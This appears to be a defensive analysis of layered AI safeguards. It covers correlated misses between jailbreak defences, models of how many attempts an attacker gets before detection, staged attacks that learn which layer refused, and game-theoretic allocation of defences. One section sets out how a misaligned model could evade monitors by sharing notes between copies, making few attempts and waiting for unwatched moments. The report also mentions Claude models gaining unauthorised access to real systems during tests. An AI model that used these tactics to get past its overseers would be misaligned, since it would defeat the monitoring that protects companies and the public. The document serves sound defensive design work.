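| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Prepares a separate attack for each safeguard | Whether the same harmful requests can get past each one |
| Shared failure on one input | Sends the same prompt to every safeguard | Whether they miss the same attempt |
| Residual of the assembled stack | Attacks all the safeguards working together | How often the attacker succeeds against the whole defence |

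**Shared vulnerable behaviours.** When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna twice with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, leaving out the guard model, ran from 0.49 to 0.65, and no pair was distinguishably above the undefended level. Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of it. Without the undefended comparison, a property of the model and the requests would have looked like strong evidence that the safeguards had common weaknesses.

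**Shared failure on one input.** Alotaibi and Ahmed then sent 800 of the attack prompts to every safeguard. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. When safeguards block almost nothing, the correlation between them can't show whether their methods share a weakness.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but the attacker succeeded almost as often as with no safeguard, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

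**Residual of the assembled stack.** This third measurement comes closest to what a defender needs to know. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared it with a prediction based on testing each safeguard separately. For the prediction, they counted a request as vulnerable only if the attacker had got it past every safeguard in those tests.

| Defence | Best safeguard alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured against the whole stack |
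|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama 2, six without the guard model | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

Multiplying the six attack success rates on Vicuna predicts 14%, about a quarter of the measured 57%. The prediction from separate tests, which accounts for requests that get past more than one safeguard, was closer but still too low. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked as a unit did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama 2, all six safeguards together did no better than the best one and refused more harmless requests.

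Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. The attack succeeds on 74% of requests against undefended Vicuna, and given the correlation of 0.62, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%. For three of the four pairs, the predicted rates were 65–67% and the measured rates were 72–76%. The randomness of the attack would produce a gap of about that size even if the safeguards had no effect on each other. Under either explanation, a defender who combines results from separate attacks will tend to overestimate the protection.

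The residual also depends on the attacker. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to another kind of automated attack, the guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%, even though the new attack used one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts. A stack that relied on the guard model would have looked much safer in the first test than in the second.

### Looking for shared weaknesses before testing

Designers can look for overlaps on paper before they have anything to test. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems safe through training or design. They listed seven conditions under which such a technique might fail:

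- Developers are unwilling to accept the loss of performance or other costs that the technique brings.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
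- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates them using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
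| Representation engineering | Developers find and change concepts inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among AI helpers, and a new model learns from the result | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions, so stacking them adds much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, and Dung and Mai suggest combining them. Only Scientist AI avoids the danger of bad generalisation, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

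The counts are Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. They rate Scientist AI and iterated amplification less favourably in their text than in their table. They also leave out monitoring and other control measures, which they expect to fail in different ways from training techniques.

The method works for control layers too. For the main route in the running example, a designer might write:

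| Condition | Permission limit | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forgot to withdraw an exception | Fails | Works | Works |
| The agent's description of its work is false but convincing | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The logging service is down | Works | Fails | Fails |

Two of the three conditions defeat both the monitor and the reviewer, so the designer should expect their misses to be correlated. Giving the reviewer the files instead of the agent's description would remove one overlap without adding a layer. No condition in the table defeats all three layers, but an adversary that searches could look for a moment when the first condition holds along with either of the others.

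### How much correlation matters against a searcher

A critic could object that these statistics matter little against an intelligent adversary, who can make layers fail at the same time even if they rarely would by chance. For example, suppose an attacker writes only actions that none of the rules in Yang's rule layer match. That layer then has a miss rate of 100%, so the square root in the correlation formula is zero and the joint miss rate equals the judge's. The attacker has removed one of two layers that looked almost independent, without any correlation between them.

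The objection is right about correlations measured on ordinary attempts. The formula itself still holds, but its miss rates and its ρ have to describe the attempts that the adversary actually sends. Alotaibi and Ahmed's three quantities show which other conclusions survive:

- Shared vulnerable behaviours show which harms an adversary could achieve against each layer if it prepared a separate attack for each. They don't show that any single attempt would get past all the layers.
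- Shared failure on one input shows whether a given set of attempts gets past several layers at once. A low rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason as in tests of a single layer.
- The residual of the assembled stack already includes the adversary's efforts to make failures coincide, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Its weakness is that the real adversary may be better than the one in the test, as the guard model's jump from 3% to 19% shows.

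Correlation on ordinary attempts is still worth measuring, because a high correlation is more informative than a low one. If two layers often miss the same ordinary attempts, an adversary can get past both without special skill. The measurement also takes little effort. In the running example, the company could send the same 500 harmful attempts to the monitor and the reviewer, and record both verdicts even when the monitor blocks an attempt. About 5 attempts should get past both layers if they are independent, and about 27 if ρ = 0.5. A company that shows the reviewer only what the monitor lets through cannot make this comparison.

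The company can then use the results to choose layers. Yang recommends testing the assembled stack as well as its parts, and so do Alotaibi and Ahmed. For the main route, that means letting testers attack the permission limit, the monitor and the reviewer together.

Lower correlation can also make the search longer. An adversary that picked at random from Yang's harmful actions would need about 19 tries on average to get one past the two judges, but about 80 to get one past the rules and a judge. In either case it could then repeat the action that worked, so the extra 60 or so failures protect the company only if somebody notices them.

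## Estimating how many attempts an adversary gets before it is caught

The joint miss rate describes one attempt, but a searcher makes many, so the defender also needs to estimate how many it can make before somebody notices and stops it. Andrew Lohn built simple models of this in *The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019) and extended them in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026).

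### Attempts that learn nothing

Lohn starts with an attacker that varies its attempts but learns nothing from them. If a route has n layers that fail independently, and each misses a share p of attempts, one attempt gets through with probability pⁿ. All of N attempts fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

In the running example, this gives:

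| Attempts | Main route, three layers | Main route with a fourth 10% layer | Side route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | Almost 100% |

Each additional layer that misses 10% of attempts lets the company withstand ten times as many attempts at the same risk. Weaker layers also multiply the number of attempts it can withstand, but by less. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each miss 43% of attempts keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, 27 such layers would do the same against five million attempts.

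N counts only attempts that have separate chances of success. Lohn points out that copies of a computer worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because they all try the same thing. AI agents could make each attempt different. Even an unchanged request can count as a new attempt against a language model, because the model's answers vary. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests word for word. The measured success rate was 100% when the answers were only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when an AI judge evaluated them, and 42% in an informal manual review.

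The formula also applies only to individual targets, not to an average across them. Suppose that 20% of attempts succeed against half of all targets and almost none succeed against the other half. The average miss rate is 10%, from which the formula would predict that 20 attempts will succeed against 88% of targets. The true figure is about 50%, because attempts against the harder half still almost always fail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 159 harmful requests to several AI models. The success rate on each request rose with more attempts as the formula predicts, but for most models the average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests very rarely succeeded.

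The results of Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 look similar. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every target had been equally weak, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% by the tenth attempt. Extra safeguards cut the success rate over 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. Later models are probably harder to attack. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of prompt injections.

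Successes also tend to come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated attack that refined its attempts step by step had 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step. This doesn't hold for every attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that prompt injection can turn slow growth in the success rate into exponential growth. Either way, a defender protecting one particular target, such as the confidential files in the running example, should use the miss rate for that target. When an average curve flattens, the remaining targets are harder, but more attempts may still succeed against them.

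### Layers that buy time

A layer that every attacker eventually breaks can still help by giving the defender time to respond, as a vault door does at a nuclear site. In Lohn's 2019 model, an attacker breaks one layer after another while the defender finds and repairs broken layers. If the attacker needs a day to break each layer and the defender needs ten days to find and repair each break, the number of broken layers climbs towards ten and levels off, because repairs then keep pace with new breaks. A defender with more than ten layers can therefore hold out even though each repair takes ten times as long as each break.

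Ten broken layers is only an average. If breaks and repairs happen at random times, more than ten layers will be down about 42% of the time, so eleven layers would not protect a defender for long. The average also grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so five would keep about 50 layers broken. Lohn warns that "playing whack-a-mole" like this is untenable for organisations that face many threats.

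An attacker that covers its tracks can be detected only while it is working on a layer. If the defender notices such work at a rate λ and each layer takes a time τ to break, the attacker gets past n layers unseen with probability e^(−λτn). If the defender's average time to notice the attacker equals the time needed to break a layer, λτ is 1 and 37% of the attackers that reach a layer get past it unseen. The defender then needs 21 layers to keep the chance of any breach at 0.1% against a million attackers, and 35 layers against a trillion.

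Lohn uses this model to ask what happens if AI speeds up both sides. If attackers and defenders become faster by the same factor, each attacker's chance of success stays the same, but more attacks happen each month. With λτ at 1, the defender would need about 14 more layers to offset a millionfold speed-up. If only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ halves and the defender needs twice as many layers. Defenders can slow attackers down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfer speeds or locking accounts. Attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

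### An attacker that keeps what it has broken

In the 2026 paper, Lohn also considers an attacker that learns. Once it has got past a layer, it can get past that layer every time. A layer with miss rate p stops (1 − p)/p attempts on average before it lets one through, which is nine attempts if it misses 10%. The attacker has to do this once for each of n layers, so on average it fails

n(1 − p)/p

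times before it gets through.

On the main route, this attacker fails 27 times on average before it succeeds, compared with 999 times for an attacker that learns nothing. Against the attacker that learns, each layer adds to the protection instead of multiplying it, so a fourth layer would raise the 27 to only 36, whereas it would raise the 999 to 9,999. The side route's single filter, which misses 2% of attempts, stops 49 on average before one gets through, so it holds out longer against this attacker than the main route's three layers together.

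Every failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker, equal to the detection rate, d. Lohn assumes that a detection ends the campaign and that the defender then repairs every broken layer, for example by changing passwords and patching software. Lohn's formula for the chance that a campaign gets past all the layers unseen is

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

The number of layers is now in the exponent, so detection makes layers multiply again.

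Lohn's main example has 15 layers that each miss 5% of attempts, a detection rate of 5%, and 100,000 separate campaigns. Getting through all 15 layers takes an average of 285 failed attempts, and the chance that none of the 285 is detected is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 campaigns succeeds is 4.4%, in line with Lohn's figure of less than 5%.

### Allowing for lucky campaigns

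This example is too optimistic because the formula treats every campaign as failing exactly 285 times. Some campaigns fail far fewer times by luck, and those are the most likely to escape notice. The April 2025 version of Lohn's paper makes the same simplification. The correction below is not in either version, but it uses the same assumptions.

Most attempts on a layer change nothing, because they fail and nobody notices. Only two events matter. The attacker may break the layer, which has probability p on each attempt, or it may fail and be traced, which has probability (1 − p)d. The chance that the break comes first is p divided by the sum of the two, or p/(p + d − pd). The attacker has to win this race at every layer, so the chance that a campaign succeeds unseen is

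[p/(p + d − pd)]ⁿ

With p and d both at 5%, the attacker gets through each layer before being caught 51% of the time. It gets past all 15 layers in about one of every 22,000 campaigns, 100 times as often as Lohn's formula gives. Successful campaigns include only about 139 failed attempts on average, fewer than half of the 285. Over 100,000 campaigns, the chance of at least one breach is 98.8%, and the defender needs 22 layers to bring that chance below 5%.

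Lohn also calculates what happens if the defender doubles the number of layers, the number of attempts needed to break each layer, or the detection rate. The correction changes these results too:

| Defence against 100,000 campaigns | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, p = 5%, d = 5% | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| 30 layers | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| p = 2.5% | 0.0000009% | 0.9% |
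| d = 10% | 0.0000009% | 1.2% |

Lohn's qualitative conclusion survives. A few more layers still offset a very large increase in the number of campaigns, although a tenfold increase takes about 3.4 more layers instead of 2.4. Lowering p or raising d still helps a great deal, but much less than Lohn's formula suggests. To keep the chance of a breach below 5% against N campaigns, the defender needs about

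(ln N + 3) / ln(1 + d(1 − p)/p)

layers.

The delay model needs a similar correction. If the time to break a layer varies at random around its average, an attacker passes each layer unseen with probability 1/(1 + λτ). When λτ is 1, this probability is 50% instead of 37%, so stopping a million attackers takes 30 layers instead of 21.

In the running example, one campaign gets through before anyone catches it with these probabilities:

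| Detection rate | Main route, attacker learns nothing | Main route, attacker keeps what it breaks | Side route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 33% | 29% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 15% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |

At a detection rate of 100%, the first failed attempt ends the campaign, so the table repeats the joint miss rates. At 0%, an attacker with unlimited time always gets through. If both routes have the same detection rate, the main route is weaker against an attacker that learns when that rate is below about 7.4%, and the side route is weaker when it is above that. If nobody reads the side route's error messages, the attacker will eventually get through there, whatever the company does about the main route.

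All these figures also assume that the layers fail independently, and correlated misses would make them worse.

### What a blocked attempt tells the attacker

Lohn's learning attacker has to know which layers it has already got past. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested how much that information helps an attacker. They protected a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with one filter on incoming requests and another on outgoing answers. The model's own training to refuse was the third layer. They then tried to get answers to requests clearly meant to cause severe harm.

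| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conventional attacks, not designed for several layers | 0% |
| Staged attack, with the attacker able to see which layer blocked each attempt | 71% |
| Staged attack prepared on a different system and transferred | 33% |

A staged attack targets the layers one at a time. A defender who ran only the conventional attacks would have concluded that the three layers together were nearly perfect.

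McKenzie and colleagues favoured the defender by letting the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies could tolerate. In other respects the defence was weaker than a commercial one. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, their summary, notes that the models were probably much smaller than those in commercial use and that the tests covered only weapons-related requests in English. The 71% also comes from the most successful of four finished attacks. However, McKenzie and colleagues report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their layers separately, so the problem is not confined to small models.

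The gap between 71% and 33% only roughly measures how much the feedback helped, because the transferred attack also used much less computing power, about 15 hours on a high-end chip compared with 507. The researchers also chose the best transferred attacks by testing them on the target's individual layers, which a real attacker without feedback could not do, so 33% may be too high for an attacker with no access. McKenzie and colleagues also expect the transferred attack to fail against filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it.

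They recommend that developers make every refusal look the same and take the same time, whichever layer is responsible. In the running example, with a detection rate of 5%, an attacker that knows which layers it has beaten gets through the main route 33% of the time, compared with 2% for one that learns nothing. For an AI agent inside a company, this would mean a single "not released" message, with the reasons in a log the agent can't read. But then an honest agent, or the person using it, can't see what to correct.

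Hiding which layer blocked an attempt makes the search longer but does not stop it. In the automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mentioned earlier, the attacker saw only whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that this attack took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330. Against GPT-5's input filter, it took about 800,000 queries and cost $210.

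Attackers do much worse when they get almost no feedback and each make only a few attempts. The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret file. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so most participants learned nothing from a failure. By the 3/n rule, the miss rate for attempts like theirs is probably below 0.05%. Willison (2026) warns, however, that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

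When Irarrázaval's assistant read several emails together, a few obvious attacks at the start also made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval had to make it read each email afresh to keep the test fair. A company defending a real system could instead let its monitor see an agent's earlier failed attempts.

### Noticing failed attempts

The UK AI Security Institute ran its attack on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. It says that so many flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. Even a very low detection rate matters when an attack takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. If half of the 660,000 queries raised a flag, and each flag had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a ban, the attacker would have almost no chance of finishing on a single account.

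The attacker might still finish by using about 33 accounts in turn, because it keeps what it has learned after a ban. Lohn's models assume that the defender repairs everything after each detection. Without repairs, an attacker on the main route with a detection rate of 5% would lose an average of 1.35 accounts and then get through. After tracing an attempt, defenders therefore have to change the layers as well as remove the account. They also have to do this if attackers share what they have learned, a possibility Lohn's model excludes because defenders might be listening.

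The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. This can raise the detection rate without producing many more false alarms. In the running example, the monitor raises 100 false alarms a day. Suppose the agent does 100 tasks a day, for an average of one false alarm per task. A reviewer who looks at a single flag can easily mistake a deliberate attempt for a false alarm. But if false alarms occur at random, a harmless task will produce eight or more only about once every 2.7 years, so the company can investigate every such task thoroughly.

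An attacker that makes all its attempts within one task, and raises a flag each time it fails, then has to get through before its eighth failure. On the main route, it succeeds only 7% of the time, even if every layer it breaks stays broken. The actual figure could be higher, because false alarms tend to cluster. One badly written task might produce dozens, and after a few such tasks the staff may stop taking the rule seriously.

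An attacker can also spread out its attempts. If it makes one attempt per task over a month, its 27 or so flags are hard to notice among 3,000 false ones. The company could respond by counting only the kinds of flags that harmless tasks should rarely cause, such as those for attempts to reach confidential files. It could also count them over a longer period and across every copy of the agent.

### When the AI system is the adversary

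Lohn's 100,000 campaigns reasonably represent outsiders, who can come back after a ban. A model inside a company may have only one campaign, because the company can withdraw every copy after one detection. With only one campaign, the total risk is the figure in the running example's table, which for the main route is 33% if the detection rate is 5% and 0.6% if it is 50%.

Running thousands of copies lets the model make more attempts, but they all count as one campaign because a detection in any copy ends it for all of them. The copies are much more dangerous if they can share what they have learned. If they can't, each copy starts from nothing, and at a detection rate of 5% the chance of getting through the main route falls from 33% to 2%. Companies therefore have a reason to control shared notes, memory files and other places where one copy could leave information for another.

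A model that wants to avoid detection also has reason to make few attempts. At a detection rate of 5%, a first attempt on the main route is about 50 times as likely to fail and be traced as to succeed, compared with about 2.5 times on the side route. A model that weighed these odds would try the main route only if it valued success more than about 50 times as much as it minded being caught. Nobody knows how a real model would weigh the odds, or whether it would weigh them.

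Such a model could also wait for a day when every layer would miss an attack, for example because the logging service is down. If 1% of days are like that, there is an 84% chance of at least one in 180 days of use. A model that can recognise such a day needs only one attempt, so the number of attempts it could have made before detection no longer matters. Its success depends on how well it can judge when nobody is watching. Waiting is risky for the model, because the company may replace it or repair the weakness first.

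Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at telling tests from ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The finding makes a clean record in tests weaker evidence that the model wouldn't wait for unwatched moments to misbehave, though it doesn't show that the model does.

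Stopping a model after one detection also requires the company to notice in time. In July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The evidence was already in the logs, but Anthropic found it only through this review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats after-the-fact monitoring separately from measures that block an action. Such monitoring can end a campaign before the next attempt, but it cannot stop an attempt that has already succeeded.

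Even when an attempt is detected quickly, its intent may be unclear. Agents constantly run into permission limits while doing honest work, and a company that withdrew its model after every blocked action could not use it. Staff may therefore mistake a deliberate attempt for confusion, repair the layers and let the model continue. Each time they do, the adversary gets another campaign. On the main route, with a detection rate of 5%, having three campaigns instead of one raises the adversary's chance of getting through from 33% to 70%.

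## Choosing between another layer and a stronger one

A company that can afford one improvement to the running example's main route could add a fourth layer or strengthen one of the existing three. Let J be the share of attempts that get past all the current layers. If the layers fail independently and the company cuts one layer's miss rate from p to p′, J falls to J × p′/p. If the company instead adds a layer that misses a share r of the attempts that all the others have missed, J falls to J × r. The new layer is therefore better if

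r < p′/p

J cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on how many layers the route already has.

Halving a layer's miss rate makes p′/p equal to 0.5, so a new layer does better if it stops more than half of what still gets through. Even a fairly poor layer can do that. On the main route, where 0.1% of attempts get through, halving one layer's miss rate leaves 0.05%, while adding a fourth layer that misses 40% of what reaches it leaves 0.04%. A fourth layer that misses 10% leaves 0.01%. To match that, the company would have to cut an existing layer's miss rate from 10% to 1%.

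The choice depends on r, the share of the first layer's misses that the new layer also misses, which can be much higher than the new layer's overall miss rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation between two layers shrinks the gain from the second but removes it only if the second misses everything the first misses. In Yang's test, the second AI judge missed about half of what the first one missed, so adding it had about the same effect as halving the first judge's miss rate. Matching the gain from adding the fixed rules would have required cutting that rate from 10.5% to about 1.3%.

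The ratio p′/p can mislead too. Yang's extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, which gives a ratio of 0.8, but they caught nothing that the three judges missed. For a company that already had those judges, the true ratio was 1. The safest way to compare two changes is to collect attempts that get past every current layer and see which change would stop more of them. Random testing finds few such attempts on a route that lets through 1 in 1,000, but testers who attack the whole stack can find them faster.

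An adversary that adapts can push r close to 1. In the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked as a unit, the second safeguard added running costs and refusals but did not measurably improve protection. In their stack of six safeguards without the guard model, adding the other five to the best one helped only about as much as cutting the best one's miss rate by 11%.

### Common causes, side routes and attackers that learn

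A shared cause of failure makes both options less useful. If a logging fault disables all three layers of the main route 1% of the time, 1.10% of attempts get through, about nine in ten of them because of the fault. Halving one layer's miss rate lowers the total only to 1.05%, and adding a layer that relies on the same log can't lower it below 1%. Adding a layer that doesn't use the log would lower the total to 0.88%, even if that layer misses 80% of attempts. Halving how often the fault occurs instead would lower it to 0.60%.

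If the searcher knows about the side route, the company should apply the rule there first, since that is the easiest route. Halving the filter's miss rate would let 1% of attempts through, while adding a second layer with r = 10% would instead let 0.2% through. But the main route lets 0.1% through, so cutting r below 5% would not help further unless the company also improved the main route. If the side route had no layer, the company could only add one, and even a layer that missed half of all attempts would halve the searcher's success rate.

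An attacker that keeps what it has broken changes the comparison more. Its chance of getting past a layer before somebody catches it is f(p) = p/(p + d − pd), where d is the detection rate, and a new layer with miss rate q beats strengthening an old one if

f(q) < f(p′)/f(p)

With a detection rate of 5%, the options for the main route compare as follows:

| Change | Chance that one attempt gets through | Chance that a learning attacker gets through before anyone catches it |
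|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 33% |
| Fourth layer that misses 10% | 0.01% | 23% |
| Fourth layer that misses 40% | 0.04% | 31% |
| Half the miss rate in one layer | 0.05% | 24% |
| Detection rate of 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

A new layer now has to miss less than about 13% of attempts, instead of less than 50%, to help more than halving an existing layer's miss rate would. A layer that misses 40% stops only 1.5 attempts on average before the attacker gets past it for good, so the defender has few chances to notice anything.

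Doubling the detection rate helps most because it makes failing at any layer riskier for the attacker. On the side route, which has only one layer, it helps about as much as halving the filter's miss rate. Either change cuts the learning attacker's chance of success from 29% to 17%, while adding a second layer that misses 10% cuts it to 20%. Against a single attempt, the second layer works better than the improved filter, leaving a 0.2% chance of success instead of 1%. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of attacker to expect before choosing.

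### Games that pose the same choice

The rule so far treats the attacker's effort as fixed. *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems* (Bier and Abhichandani, 2003) uses game theory to look for the best defence against an attacker who also plays as well as possible. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) extends this work to systems that combine series and parallel parts, such as those with several routes that each have several layers.

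In Azaiez and Bier's model, the attacker sees the defences, attacks each part at most once, and continues until it succeeds or has no way left to succeed. It chooses the order of attack that costs it least on average. Money spent on defending a part makes it more expensive to attack, but no less likely to fall. The defender tries to make the attacker's cheapest plan as expensive as possible.

In a series system, such as a set of alternative routes, the defender should first protect the part that offers the attacker the best chance of success relative to the cost of attacking it. Once that part is no more attractive than the next one, the defender should strengthen both together. In a parallel system, such as the layers on one route, the defender should strengthen the *strongest* part first if all parts cost the same to attack.

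Suppose an attacker must get through two layers, each taking 10 units of effort to attack, and that layer A withstands 90% of attacks and layer B 50%. The attacker does best to start with A, because it will usually fail there and can give up without attacking B. Its expected effort is 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11, compared with 15 if it starts with B. If the defender adds 5 to the effort of attacking A, the attacker's lowest expected effort rises to 16. Adding 5 to the effort of attacking B instead raises it only to 11.5.

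This result doesn't apply directly to the running example, where the agent meets the layers in a fixed order and can't start with the strongest. Azaiez and Bier also acknowledge that some computer attacks cost the attacker almost nothing. For those, it would be more plausible to model defensive spending as reducing the chance of success. But the formula for a learning attacker also favours improving the stronger layer. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, such an attacker has a 66% chance of getting past two layers with miss rates of 10% and 50%. Halving the better layer's miss rate cuts this to 49%, while halving the worse one's cuts it only to 60%, because a good layer produces more failures for someone to notice. But halving a 10% miss rate may take much more work than halving a 50% one.

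*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides a budget between adding parts and protecting them. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over all or some of the parts. A simplified version, in which each side has a budget of 10 and each part costs 1 before any spending on protection, shows what the best division depends on. As in Hausken's earlier model, a part's chance of falling equals the attacker's share of the total effort spent on it, and the defence fails only if every part falls.

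A system with one part then fails 53% of the time, one with three parts 20%, and one with five 13%. With more than five, the failure rate rises again, reaching 42% with nine, because the defender has little money left to protect them. If each part costs 4 instead of 1, a system with one well-protected part fails 63% of the time, and one with two poorly protected parts fails 69% of the time. The higher a layer's fixed cost, including the work of building and maintaining it, the stronger the case for improving existing layers.

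The other two games concern the number of routes. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has an advantage on each, and sometimes the defender does best to surrender without a fight.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, let the defender also have redundant targets, all of which the attacker must beat to get through. Both sides commit their forces at the same time, and the larger force wins each target for certain. If each layer is a target, a route with n layers adds 1/n to the defender's exposure, E. The defender's relative strength is

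α = v_D/(v_A × E)

where v_D is the value of a successful defence to the defender and v_A the value of a successful attack to the attacker. If α is at least 1, the attacker stays away with probability 1 − 1/α. If α is below 1, the attacker always attacks, and the defender gives up on the whole system with probability 1 − α.

Suppose that a successful defence is worth twice as much to the company as a leak is to the attacker:

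| Change in the running example | Exposure | Chance that the attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 | 33% |
| Fourth layer on the main route | 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 | 38% |
| Second layer on the side route | 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 | 58% |
| Side route removed | 1/3 = 0.33 | 83% |

As in the simpler calculations, adding a second layer to the side route helps far more than adding a fourth to the main route. The fourth layer does help slightly here, because it lets the defender guard the main route with less effort.

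Redundancy works in this model because the attacker doesn't know which layer is defended. The defender puts force on at most one layer of each route at a time, chosen at random, so the attacker has to beat every layer on a route. An adversary that could test the layers first would find out which one is defended, so the result fits surprise audits better than a monitor that runs all the time.

Kovenock and Roberson also find that the attacker strikes at most one route at a time, whereas in Clark and Konrad's model it attacks every front. In Kovenock and Roberson's model the larger force always wins a fight, while in Clark and Konrad's it is only more likely to win. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) had people play both versions. When the larger force always won, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time, as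 predicted. When it was only more likely to win, they still did so almost 45% of the time, although the theory predicted that they would spread their forces evenly. A route that has not been attacked may therefore still be unsafe, since the attacker may not have chosen it yet.

A company may also be able to protect everything at once, for example with a check on all outgoing files. *Combined Series and Parallel Systems Subject to Individual versus Overarching Defense* (2013) models an attacker who has to breach both a part's own protection and a layer around the whole system. In this model, the defender always prefers to have both.

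### False alarms from several layers

If three layers each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of harmless actions trigger at least one alarm. In the running example, where the agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, about 297 are interrupted, compared with 100 for a single layer. A fourth such layer would raise the number to 394.

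A fair comparison between adding a layer and strengthening one should therefore allow the same number of false alarms for each option. For example, the company could compare a new layer that flags 1% of harmless actions with a stricter setting that makes the existing monitor flag 2% instead of 1%. The company could also block an action only if at least two of the three layers flag it. False alarms would then fall to 0.03%, but the joint miss rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%.

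When layers overlap more, they miss more of the same attacks but raise fewer false alarms in total. If all three layers flag the same harmless actions, the total stays at 1%. A layer that behaves very differently from the others is likely to catch more of what they miss, but also to interrupt more harmless work.

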